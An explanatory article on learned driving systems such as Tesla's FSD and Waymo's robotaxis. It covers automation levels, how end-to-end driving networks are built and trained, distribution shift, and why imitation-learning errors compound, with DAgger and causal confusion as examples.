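# Learned driving systems such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving: what they learn, where they generalise poorly, and how their safety can be shown

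## What is a learned driving system, and who is responsible for the driving?

A learned driving system is software that drives a car, or helps a person drive it, using neural networks trained on large amounts of recorded driving. The two best-known examples in the United States are Full Self-Driving (FSD), which Tesla sells to owners of its cars, and the software in robotaxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google. Waymo's robotaxis carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel.

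Computers have steered cars on public roads since the 1990s. Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan* begins with Ernst Dickmanns, a German engineer whose Mercedes sedans drove themselves for 95% of a 1,600-kilometre route in 1995. Google began its self-driving project in 2009 and turned it into Waymo in 2016. Machine learning became central to self-driving after 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won an image-recognition contest. By 2016, Tesla was fitting all its cars with cameras and a computer meant for eventual self-driving.

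### The driving task and the network

Engineers call the moment-to-moment work of driving the "dynamic driving task". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* lists its parts as steering, braking, accelerating, monitoring the car and the road, and working out when to change lanes, turn or signal. SAE International (2016), the engineering society behind the standard definitions, excludes the choice of whether, when and where to travel from the task, so a passenger who types in an address is not driving.

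The driving task has four steps, which repeat many times a second. When a car comes up behind a delivery van stopped in its lane, the system must first find the van, the lane markings and an oncoming cyclist (sensing). It must then estimate where the van and cyclist will be over the next few seconds (predicting), choose a path and speed, perhaps waiting until the cyclist has passed (planning), and steer and brake accordingly (control). Some developers build a separate part for each step, while others train one network to do the whole job.

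A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a driving network the input *x* is what the sensors have just recorded, such as the brightness of every pixel. The output *a* is a path, or a steering and acceleration command. The parameters θ fix how the one turns into the other:

a = f(x, θ)

Engineers set the parameters by training the network, not by writing them by hand. They feed in recorded situations for which they have a good answer, often what a human driver did, and measure how far the network's output is from that answer. A computer then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a huge number of examples. Training requires data centres. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists two training clusters in Texas, one of more than 90 megawatts and one of more than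 115.

The parameters normally stay fixed while the system is in use. The car's computer only applies them to new images, so a car that misjudges a junction one day will have the same parameters when it returns the next. Improvements come with new versions, through a process that Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's senior director of AI, called a "data engine". As Miller describes it, Tesla looks for situations that the system handles badly, collects similar recordings from customers' cars, retrains the network on them and sends out the result as an update. In November 2026 Tesla began to release version 15 of FSD, which Elon Musk says has roughly ten times as many parameters as version 14. The technology site techAU points out that Tesla has not published the counts.

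### Levels of automation

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels. An earlier SAE summary sheet, *Automated driving*, distinguishes the levels by who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road, and who takes over when the system cannot continue.

| Level | SAE's name | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Stepping in |
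|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Human | Human | Human |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Human and system share | Human | Human |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | System | Human | Human |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | Human, on request |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | System | System | System, within stated limits |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | System | System | System, wherever a human could drive |

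FSD in customers' cars is Level 2, and Waymo's service is Level 4. At Level 2, the system steers and brakes while a human watches the road and remains responsible. SAE uses the term "driver assistance" only for Level 1, but American regulators and most drivers also use it for Level 2. SAE's 2021 revision groups both levels as "driver support". CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) welcomes this as a way to keep people from mistaking such systems for automated ones. Level 4 is automated driving in the proper sense, because the system does all the driving within its limits. If it cannot continue, it must end the trip safely without relying on anyone in the car.

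An SAE level describes how driving is divided between the human and the system, so a very capable system can have a low level. SAE International assigns these roles according to the design of the feature that is switched on, regardless of what the people in the car do. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, even while neglecting that role. Likewise, an FSD trip across a city is still a Level 2 trip even if the human never corrects the system.

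FSD does not quite fit the scheme. The 2016 edition describes Level 2 as control of steering and speed with only a limited ability to detect and respond to objects and events. Tesla's update for the second quarter of 2026 includes traffic lights, pedestrians, merges, cars cutting in and parking at the kerb among the things FSD handles, which looks much more like the complete task. FSD remains at Level 2 because Tesla requires a driver to supervise it. A footnote in the update reads: "Active driver supervision required; does not make the vehicle autonomous."

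### One piece of software at two levels

A company can therefore sell software as driver assistance and operate the same software as automated driving. Tesla does something close to this with its ride-hailing service, Robotaxi, which uses FSD (Supervised) with a safety driver in the San Francisco Bay Area. Tesla lists the service's operations in Texas and Florida as unsupervised. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, told investors in October 2026 that the Model Y Robotaxis and the Cybercab, a two-seater without steering wheel or pedals, run the same software, and that customers would get it with version 15. According to techAU, he added that customers' cars would still have to join Tesla's geofences (boundaries on a map outside which a car may not drive itself) and its fleet management before they could run without a driver. On that account, customers' cars would differ from Robotaxis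 in where they may go, who looks after them, and whether Tesla is prepared to run them without a human driver.

Tesla's cars do not all run the same version of the software, though. Tesla tested version 15 in its Robotaxis for months while its customers drove with version 14, and cars with an older computer run a reduced "lite" version. So for much of 2026, a good record in one fleet reflected somewhat different software from that in the other.

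The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, keeps separate crash files for the two kinds of operation, and the Cybercab appears in both. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) counts four crashes in each, so a total taken from only one file would miss half of them. The four in the automated-driving file all happened in Austin at 5 mph or less. The other four involved Cybercabs that Tesla had fitted with steering wheels and staffed with test drivers, and one of those cars was travelling at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia.

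People outside the car can also have a part in the driving. Under the 2021 definitions, as CleanTechnica explains, a person who gives *remote assistance* tells a stuck vehicle where to go while the system keeps driving. In *remote driving*, a person elsewhere takes over all the driving, and this no longer counts as automated driving. Tesla's safety report for its Robotaxis covers collisions in which a remote operator was assisting the car or had taken control of it, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026). So a person may have been driving the car for part of a trip even if the driver's seat was empty. Who pays after a crash depends on local law, not on SAE's roles.

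### Where a system is meant to work, and where its training runs out

The "stated limits" of a Level 4 system are its *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours its engineers designed it for. According to AutoGuide, Tesla confines its driverless rides to low-speed surface streets and parking lots inside a geofence, so a motorway trip to the airport falls outside the domain. Companies widen these limits gradually. Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). In November, Tesla extended the hours of its driverless service to run day and night.

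A company chooses its operational design domain, but it has much less control over *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in a network's training and those that arise in use. Suppose that nearly all the recordings come from dry streets. When it first snows, the snow covers lane markings that were visible in almost every training example, and the parameters are still the ones that suited dry streets. Nothing in the formula a = f(x, θ) makes the network stop. It produces a steering command for any image, and a bad command has the same form as a good one. If the company has included snow in the domain, the shift occurs within the official limits.

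The *long tail* is the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. In August 2026, a Cybercab carrying a safety monitor hit a big pothole full of water in an Austin parking lot, AutoGuide reports. In its notes for version 15, Tesla promises better detection of potholes, chains, small animals and debris, and avoidance of deep standing water. These seem to be a few examples from the long tail. To use invented numbers, suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd situation, and a car meets each kind once in a million miles on average. Many drivers would never meet a given kind in their lifetime, but the car would meet one of the 1,000 kinds every 1,000 miles on average. A network that can handle 900 of them would still meet one it can't handle every 10,000 miles.

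### The systems on the road in late 2026

FSD (Supervised) is in far more cars than any robotaxi software. Tesla reported 1.74 million active subscriptions for the third quarter of 2026, 67% more than a year earlier. The figure includes outright purchases but not free trials (ClubAlfa, *Tesla consegna 486.532 auto nel terzo trimestre, ma l’utile crolla del 43%*, 2026). Customers use FSD in North America, South Korea and Australia, among other places, and by October they were using it in nine European Union countries (苏, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, 2026). Tesla was still seeking approval in China. FSD senses the road with eight cameras and uses no radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses).

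Tesla's Robotaxi service, which uses the same camera-only approach, opened in Austin in June 2025 using Model Ys with a safety monitor in the passenger seat. Tesla dates its fully driverless mileage from 22 January 2026. In November the Hindi-language newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) listed eight cities with 24-hour service: Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. Service in the Bay Area was still supervised. The Cybercab joined the service in Austin in September. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) reports that it joined in Dallas on 19 November. Tesla has also begun to offer Cybercabs to private buyers, with the first deliveries planned for December. Because the car has no steering wheel, its owners cannot take over as drivers.

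The size of this fleet is uncertain because Texas's public register of automated vehicles lists the cars that a company may run, which may not all be on the road. Tesla had 42 entries in late May, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026). By 25 November it had 1,556, of which 822 were Cybercabs, according to Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y* (2026). Another 285 the next day brought the Cybercabs to 1,107, of which riders had logged only 518 on the road, according to Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*. Riders will have missed some.

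Tesla's mileage figures are similarly uncertain. The company reported 3.1 million driverless miles up to 18 October, about two thirds of them in Austin. On 2 December it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari could not establish whether that total included supervised driving (*Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*).

Waymo is much further along. It had roughly 4,000 cars in October, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026), and served 15 cities in eight states with more than half a million paid rides a week, according to *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* (UA.News, 2026). Waymo discloses little about where its cars are, but Bloomberg's estimates, reproduced in September in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), put more than 1,200 around San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more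 than 500 in Phoenix, with smaller fleets elsewhere. By the end of June, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel and was adding about 50 million a quarter (*Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*, El Español, 2026). Its cars use lidar, radar, cameras and detailed maps of the area.

Other companies supply driving software to carmakers. Wayve, based in London, adapts its networks to whichever cameras, radar and lidar the carmaker fits. Nvidia, the chip maker, offers the car's computer along with the software, and its reference design combines all three kinds of sensor.

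Teslarati took the Cybercab's arrival in Dallas as validation that the software can transfer to new environments. The launch shows that Tesla was confident enough to carry passengers there. How well founded that confidence was depends on what good driving on familiar roads implies about driving on unfamiliar ones. Fleet sizes and mileages cannot settle this by themselves, because they cover only roads the cars have already driven.

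## How does the network turn camera video into steering and braking?

Tesla's current software feeds video from all the car's cameras into one neural network, which outputs steering and acceleration commands many times a second. Before version 12, Tesla used neural networks mostly to describe the scene, and code written by engineers to determine the car's response. Tesla explained its older designs in some detail, but it has described the newer ones in release notes and conference talks that leave readers to infer much of how they work.

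### From single images to a view from above

Around 2017 Tesla's cars mostly kept to one highway lane, and their networks processed one image at a time. *Tesla AI Day 2021* (Karpathy, Elluswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes the layout Tesla settled on, called a HydraNet. A shared "backbone" turned each image into features, which are lists of numbers summarising what different parts of the image contain. Separate "heads" then used those features, one to find cars, another to find traffic lights and another to find lane lines. Sharing the backbone reduced computation, and engineers could retrain one head without retesting the others.

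This approach failed when Tesla worked on Smart Summon, which brings a parked car to its owner. Because a car moves through three-dimensional space, Tesla's code had to project each kerb from the image onto the ground, which required a very accurate distance for every pixel. Kerbs that looked right in the image came out badly distorted on the ground. Large vehicles were also a problem because one could stretch across five of the eight cameras, with no single image showing all of it.

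Tesla's answer was to feed all eight images into a single network whose output is a grid of the surroundings seen from above, usually called a bird's-eye view. Suppose one cell of the grid is to show whether there is a kerb 20 metres ahead. Simple geometry gives a rough idea of where in the images to look, but the road may slope, or a truck may hide the spot. Tesla therefore used a transformer, the type of network behind language models, which learns where the useful evidence lies. Each grid cell *i* has a list of numbers called a query, *q*, and each piece of an image *j* has a key, *k*, and a value, *v*. The network fills the cell with a weighted sum:

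cell i = Σ w(i, j) · v(j)

The weight w(i, j) increases with how closely the query matches the key, so the pieces of the image relevant to the cell contribute most.

A single instant of video can't show whether a car is parked, or that a cyclist has just passed behind a van. So Tesla added a memory, which stored a new set of features about every 27 milliseconds and another each time the car had travelled a fixed distance. With a memory based only on time, the lane arrows that the car passed on its way to a junction could drop out while it waited at a long red light.

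### Occupancy networks

Heads that detect fixed categories of objects have trouble with objects that fit none of them. Elluswamy's *CVPR'22 WAD Keynote* (2022) gives the example of a pickup truck that looked like a fence. Tesla's moving-object network classified the truck correctly while it was moving, but no longer counted it as a moving object after it had stood at a traffic light for several minutes. Tesla intended its other obstacle network only for fixed objects such as walls and trees, so both networks could miss the truck.

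An occupancy network detects objects without having to identify them. It divides the space around the car into small blocks, called voxels, and estimates the probability that each one is occupied. It also estimates how the contents are moving, because otherwise the car ahead on a highway would look like a wall across the lane. The calculation took 10 milliseconds on the car's computer.

Knowing that a space is occupied doesn't tell a car whether it can drive through it. Elluswamy's *CVPR'23 WAD Keynote* (2023) gives the examples of smoke and flying paper. By then Tesla's network also predicted lanes one piece at a time, much as a language model produces words. When the markings were ambiguous, it would choose either one lane or two rather than average the possibilities, which might give one and a half.

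### The hand-written planner

All these outputs went to a planner, which in 2021 was still mostly conventional code. At AI Day, Elluswamy took the case of a car that must change lanes twice before a left turn. The planner first tried out thousands of rough manoeuvres. An early lane change meant braking hard, and a late one risked missing the turn. Having picked the best candidate, it adjusted the path in small steps to make it smooth. It compared paths by a cost, which in simplified form is:

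cost = w₁ × closeness to obstacles + w₂ × travel time + w₃ × discomfort

The planner also ran separately for every other relevant road user, to work out who was likely to give way.

Elluswamy expected this to become too slow on less orderly roads, and used a parking problem to show why. A standard search algorithm examined 400,000 positions to find a way into the space. Given a suggested route, it still examined 22,000, but a search guided by a neural network needed only 288. At the time, Tesla planned to run a neural planner alongside the hand-written one. In the 2023 keynote, Elluswamy described planning as "one more task" for the network.

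### Versions 12 to 15

Version 12 replaced the planner for city driving. Its release note, reproduced in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, describes "a single end-to-end neural network trained on millions of video clips" in place of more than 300,000 lines of code. Version 11 had code for roundabouts, but Musk said at a demonstration covered by InsideEVs that version 12 has no line of code to indicate that there is a roundabout.

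Tesla then moved more of the driving into the network. At the end of October 2024, the company's AI team said it had released end-to-end highway driving to about 50,000 customers (Teslarati, 2024). Tesla widely released version 13 to cars with its AI4 computer in December 2024, according to Electrek (2024). Release notes in Tessie's *Version 2025.26.7.10* (2025) show that version 13 added parking and reversing.

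Version 13 also took in full-resolution video at 36 frames a second. According to the notes in Tesla Oracle's *Tesla starts FSD v13 rollout to early access non-employees (Release Notes)*, Tesla used 4.2 times as much data and five times as much training compute, and halved the delay between light reaching the camera and the car responding. The notes give no baselines, so these ratios can't be converted into absolute figures.

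For version 14.3, Tesla upgraded the reinforcement learning stage, in which a network learns from rewards and penalties for its actions. Electrek reports that Tesla also rewrote the software that prepares the network to run on the car's chip and claimed a 20% faster reaction time.

Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) prints the release notes for version 15, which list a new vision encoder, the first part of the network, which turns images into features. Tesla trained the encoder on millions of internet videos and also uses it in its humanoid robot, Optimus. Tesla has also begun to train route choice on the routes its fleet's drivers prefer, but so far only for the start and end of a trip. For the rest of the trip, the "end-to-end" network still follows a route chosen elsewhere in the software.

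How much separate code remains is partly guesswork. The version 13.2.9 notes on Tessie's page mention a "redesigned controller for smoother, more accurate tracking". Such a controller needs a planned path or speed to follow, which suggests that some other software still sits between the network's output and the wheels. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* suggests that Tesla and Wayve may play down how modular their systems are because investors like a radically new approach. Its evidence is a Wayve diagram that includes a separate safety component, and it has nothing comparable on Tesla.

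### Two billion tokens in, two out

The fullest account of the current design comes from Elluswamy's talks. In an October talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) said that the network no longer has to identify vehicles or road edges as a separate step before it acts. It takes in video, the route, and the car's own speed and motion, and outputs the next action. In a June talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) also listed maps and sound as inputs. He said that each car has two main chips with a copy of the networks on each. The chips check each other, and either can drive the car if the other fails.

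Elluswamy says that the network reduces about two billion "tokens" of input to two, the next steering and the next acceleration. A token is one unit of data as the network receives it, such as a small patch of an image. His illustration uses seven cameras of 5 megapixels each and 30 seconds of history. Assuming 36 frames a second and patches of 5 by 5 pixels, the sum is:

- 7 cameras × 36 frames a second × 30 seconds = 7,560 frames
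- 7,560 frames × 5 million pixels = 37.8 billion pixels
- 37.8 billion pixels ÷ 25 pixels per patch ≈ 1.5 billion tokens

An eighth camera would bring the total to 1.7 billion. Sound and speed readings add very little, because sound sampled 48,000 times a second comes to less than 1.5 million values in 30 seconds. The "two billion" figure is therefore rounded up generously.

The token count also depends heavily on patch size. Patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a common choice in image networks, would give about 148 million tokens, and treating each pixel as a token would give nearly 38 billion. Elluswamy (2026) said in a February talk, which had the same title as his June talk, that the number "depends on how you tokenize it", and in June he called the set-up an illustration and not the exact configuration.

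Even the smallest of these totals is a lot for a car's computer to process. Tesla's network issues 36 commands a second, which leaves about 28 milliseconds for each. But most of the 30 seconds of video is the same from one command to the next. Under the assumptions above, each step adds seven new frames, or 1.4 million tokens, so a network could keep a condensed record of earlier frames, as Tesla's 2021 design did.

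Tesla has not explained how it condenses the video now. *Towards Efficient and Effective Multi-Camera Encoding for End-to-End Driving* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one published method. Its encoder, Flex, condenses all the image tokens, across cameras and moments, into a small set of "scene tokens", and learns from the data what those should hold. Unlike the bird's-eye grid, Flex has no built-in three-dimensional geometry.

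Elluswamy says the difficulty is producing the right two numbers for the right reason. If branches happened to be shaking in many of the clips in which drivers braked, a network could learn to brake for shaking branches. A cue that predicts the right action in the training data but isn't the reason for it is called a *shortcut*. With so much input, there are a great many possible shortcuts, and Tesla's main remedy is to choose its training clips carefully.

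### How Tesla finds the rare clips

By Elluswamy's rough estimate, Tesla's customers produce 500 years of driving data a day, or about 4.4 million hours. Tesla could not store it all, and most of it is uneventful highway driving. So the cars pick out the useful moments first. In the October talk Elluswamy listed some of the methods:

- *Triggers* are explicit conditions that mark a clip as interesting.
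- *Small neural networks* look for particular scenes. A school bus or a crossing fire engine would be a natural target.
- *Comparison with the outcome* checks what the model predicted against what then happened. A large gap marks a situation that the model handles badly or hasn't met.

Triggers and small networks find only the situations an engineer thought to look for. Comparing the driving network's output with what the driver did can turn up others, although a difference may only mean that the driver behaved unusually. Tesla also collects such clips while people are driving manually. Staging these situations would be hard because it would take many vehicles moving at the right speeds and would often be dangerous.

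The move to one network also changed the labels Tesla needs for each clip. In 2021 it had more than 1,000 people labelling data, along with software that reconstructed each scene in three dimensions to mark kerbs and lanes. Those labels still help, but an end-to-end network can be trained mainly to reproduce what the human driver did with the wheel and pedals, which the recording already contains.

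Elluswamy credits this data for the Tesla's response in one of his favourite clips. A car ahead starts to spin on a highway and moves out of the Tesla's path, towards a barrier that will bounce it back. The Tesla brakes before the other car hits the barrier, at about 4 metres per second squared, well over a third of the maximum he gives for Tesla's cars. The clip shows that the network can respond early to a developing crash, but not how often it does, because Tesla chose the clip. Elluswamy also presented no comparison with a network trained on less of this data.

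### Why use one network?

Elluswamy's favourite argument uses a clip of a large puddle covering a Tesla's lane on a two-way road. The car can drive through the puddle or cross into the oncoming lane, and a planner like Tesla's old one would need a penalty for each. If the oncoming lane always has the higher penalty, the car drives through every puddle, but if the puddle does, the car crosses even when traffic is coming. The right choice depends on how deep the water looks, whether anyone is coming, and how far ahead the road is visible, since a bend may hide oncoming traffic. An engineer can add a term for each of these, but must then weight it against all the others, and the next unusual scene will need more terms. In the clip, the view is clear and the Tesla goes round the puddle.

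A second argument is that information gets lost between modules. Elluswamy shows one car waiting for the last of a group of chickens to cross the road and another backing away from geese that are standing still. He says the difference lies in subtle cues such as how the birds' legs are moving. If a perception module passes on only "bird, 12 metres ahead, speed zero", the planner cannot recover that cue. The module's uncertainty is also hard to pass on in full.

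He also argues that a network's delay is predictable, because it does roughly the same arithmetic whatever is in front of the cameras. The old planner took longer to respond when there were more road users to plan for.

The puddle example is a good argument against writing values by hand, but a weaker one against modules, because a separate planning module can still learn those values from data. Tesla proposed something close to this in 2021. The bird example is a stronger argument against modules, but only those that communicate through categories chosen by engineers.

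Defenders of modular systems answer that a single network is hard to inspect. In a modular system, engineers who know what objects were in a scene can check whether the perception module found them all, without driving the car. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns of "black box" failures, in which nobody can easily work out why the system acted as it did.

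Modules also make it easier to impose firm rules. In a hand-written planner, an engineer can require the car to stop completely at a stop sign. At the version 12 demonstration, the car slowed at a stop sign but drove through without stopping. Elluswamy said during the demonstration that only 0.5% of human drivers come to a full stop, and Musk said that Tesla had specially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted.

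### Waymo's design

Waymo's current system combines features of both designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three large components:

- The *sensor fusion encoder* combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It puts out a list of objects and also "embeddings", which are learned lists of numbers that can hold details no engineer thought to name.
- The *driving VLM* is a vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini model to interpret unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is clear, it can signal that the car should turn round or take another route.
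- The *world decoder* takes in the output of both. It predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car.

Waymo divides the work this way partly for speed. It says vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and weak at judging space, so the sensor fusion encoder handles whatever needs a fast reaction. Waymo has built a chip for it, which ServeTheHome covered at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026. The full-size models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to imitate the large "teacher" models.

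Waymo trains the components together. When the decoder's output is wrong, training traces the error back through the decoder to the two components that feed it, and adjusts the parameters in all three. Understanding AI reports that Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo therefore uses "end-to-end" to describe how a network is trained, not how it is laid out. By that definition, Waymo's network is both modular and end-to-end. The embeddings also partly answer Elluswamy's complaint about lost information, since they could carry details such as the movement of a bird's legs.

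Unlike the design Elluswamy describes, Waymo's has a "validation layer" in the car that checks every path the main model proposes and blocks any that would break a physical limit or traffic law, or risk a collision. Waymo calls the layer independent and a "hard backstop", but also says that it is AI-based and that the world decoder supplies some of the signals it uses. If the main model failed to detect a pedestrian, the layer might not catch the error unless it had another source of information. Waymo has not said in its posts how much the layer and the main model overlap.

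Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that the company had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. Waymo's posts give no figures for that comparison. Waymo has published work on EMMA, a research model that goes from camera images to a planned path. According to Fortune (2025), EMMA needs a lot of computing power, handles only a few image frames and uses neither lidar nor radar. Those are good reasons not to put EMMA in a robotaxi, but they don't all apply to a network that Tesla built to run on long video in a car. Axios also notes that standards favouring long experience would favour Waymo. Tesla now carries passengers without a driver, so its design can support driverless service, though it has done so over far fewer miles than Waymo's.

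### Looking inside a single network

Tesla's answer to the black-box objection is that the network that produces the steering can also produce other outputs, which engineers can use to find faults. Elluswamy lists vehicles, traffic lights, road boundaries and occupied space. The network can also generate an explanation of a decision in words, and it can reconstruct the scene in three dimensions from the camera images using Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft-edged blobs. Traditional Gaussian splatting can take half an hour or more per clip, but Elluswamy says Tesla's version takes a few hundred milliseconds.

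If a car parks too close to its neighbour and the reconstruction puts the neighbour half a metre too far away, engineers have a likely cause and can adjust the training. In another of his examples, cones block the road and the network describes the closure in words before changing the route. Training on these extra outputs may also improve the driving, because a network that has to locate vehicles correctly is less likely to rely on shaking branches.

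Elluswamy goes further and calls the outputs "reasoning traces" that help give guarantees about rare situations. That is more than they can support. In simplified form, the network first turns the input *x* into internal features *h*, and then uses those features for two different jobs:

h = encoder(x)

action = driving head(h)

description = description head(h)

A correct description shows that the features contain the information, but not that the driving head used it. At a road closure, the network's description might correctly include the cones while the car stops only because the car in front is braking. At the next closure, with no car ahead, the description could be just as accurate and the car might drive on. To find out whether the cones affect the driving, engineers would have to change one thing at a time, for example by removing the cones from the video and checking whether the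 car still stops.

Elluswamy said in his February talk that producing all these outputs takes too long in a moving car, so Tesla can attach them during training and detach them for driving. In October he called everything the network produces besides the control commands "auxiliary". An explanation that engineers generate afterwards from a recording also calls for care, because it may be accurate but played no part in the drive.

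The same caution applies to the display in version 15, which generates a live view of the road and of what FSD plans to do. If a pedestrian appears on the screen, the software has registered someone there, but the driver still has to watch whether the car slows down.

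## What does a network learn from copying human drivers, and why do small errors grow?

Most end-to-end driving networks learn by *imitation learning*, in which engineers train a network to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. Suppose a company has N recorded moments. For each moment *i* it has the sensor input xᵢ and the human's action aᵢ, such as a steering angle. Training searches for the parameters θ that make the average error as small as possible:

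average error = (1/N) Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ, θ), aᵢ )

Here ℓ measures how far the network's action is from the human's. If ℓ is the difference in steering angle, and the human turned the wheel 5 degrees where the network would have turned it 3, that moment adds 2 to the sum. Researchers usually also give the network a route command, such as "turn left", because the same view of a junction may come before a left turn in one recording and a right turn in another.

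A network can learn from recordings of human drivers without endangering anyone, but the recordings cover only the situations those drivers got into. Suppose the network steers slightly too far to the right on a straight road, and after a few seconds the car is half a metre off centre. People seldom let that happen, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back, and the network's next command is more likely to be wrong than its last. The car then drifts further, into situations with even fewer examples. In effect, the network has caused its own distribution shift. A network that sorts photographs doesn't have this problem, because mislabelling one photograph has no effect on the next.

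### How fast errors can grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such errors can grow with the square of the length of the drive. Suppose a drive consists of T decisions, and each costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (bad). Let *e* be the network's error rate, meaning how often its action differs from the human's in the situations on the human's own drives. Then:

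cost of the network's drive ≤ cost of the human's drive + T²e

At 10 decisions a second, a one-minute drive has T = 600. If the network makes one error in 10,000 decisions, e = 0.0001. The drive then has at most 600 × 600 × 0.0001 = 36 extra bad steps on average, or 3.6 seconds of bad driving. If each error affected only the step on which it happened, the average would be T × e = 0.06 extra bad steps.

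The gap arises because one error can lead to others. With 600 steps in the minute and a 0.0001 chance of error at each, the chance of an error somewhere is about 6%. In the worst case, the car never recovers and every later step is wrong too. If the errors all come at the very start, 6% of drives get all 600 steps wrong, an average of 0.06 × 600 = 36 wrong steps per drive. If they are spread evenly over the minute, the average is about half that. Doubling the drive to two minutes raises the worst case from 36 to 144, while the average without compounding rises only from 0.06 to 0.12.

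On most roads, errors are easier to correct than this. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell account for that in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) with a number *u*, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if an expert takes over straight afterwards. The extra cost is then at most *u* × T × e. If a good driver could always correct the error within two seconds, *u* would be about 20, and the one-minute drive would have at most 1.2 bad steps. If the error puts the car in front of a truck, no driver may be able to correct it. In that case *u* can be as large as T, and the bound can rise to T² × e.

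In this more hopeful formula, *e* is the error rate in the situations that the network itself reaches, and a low error rate on human recordings doesn't guarantee a low *e*. For example, a vehicle in *Vision-based Autonomous Driving for Unstructured Environments Using Imitation Learning* (2022) drove in the same place where the researchers had collected its training data, though on other days, and still couldn't avoid obstacles well enough. Its errors could grow because it had never learned how to recover.

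### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which collects training examples from the network's own drives:

1. Record an expert driving, and train a network on the recordings.
2. Let the network drive, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain the network, and return to step 2.

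One test of DAgger used the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space so that a kart can fall off the edge. A very simple controller adjusted the steering five times a second, using a 25-by-19-pixel version of the screen. Each of 20 training rounds added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples. When all the laps came from the human expert, adding more didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly alike and hardly ever showed a kart in trouble. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

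In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The imitator often ended up right against an obstacle and stayed there, because no recording showed how to get out of that position.

DAgger's guarantee holds only if an expert can label the new situations and some setting of the parameters does well on all the collected data together. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to T. The proof also assumes that the error function is strongly convex (bowl-shaped), which is generally not true for deep networks. The network's performance stays close to the expert's only if the expert could recover from the network's mistakes.

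The hardest part of using DAgger on a public road is letting a half-trained network get into dangerous situations. An easier substitute is to push an expert driver off course on purpose. Codevilla, López and colleagues did this in a simulator for *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), disturbing the steering for half a second to two seconds at a time. They trained the network on the expert's corrections but not on the disturbances. When a driver takes over from FSD (Supervised), the correction is closer to what DAgger collects, because it starts from a situation the network got into. But drivers correct only the errors they notice, and they may take over late.

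### Shortcuts

Some errors come from copying the right action for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that records both the road and a dashboard brake light. In the recordings, the light is almost always on when the driver is braking and off otherwise. A network can therefore get a low error by braking whenever the light is on, and it will do equally well on recordings that engineers held back from training. But when the network is driving, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so the car doesn't brake when a pedestrian steps out. If engineers cover the dashboard in the training recordings, the network has to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian.

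They tested the idea on two standard control problems and three Atari games. For each, they trained two networks of the same design on the same demonstrations, but let one also see the expert's previous action. In the Atari games, this action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the networks predicted the expert's actions with close to zero error on demonstrations held back from training. But the networks that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the network that saw the previous action predicted the expert's moves better than the other network but scored fewer points.

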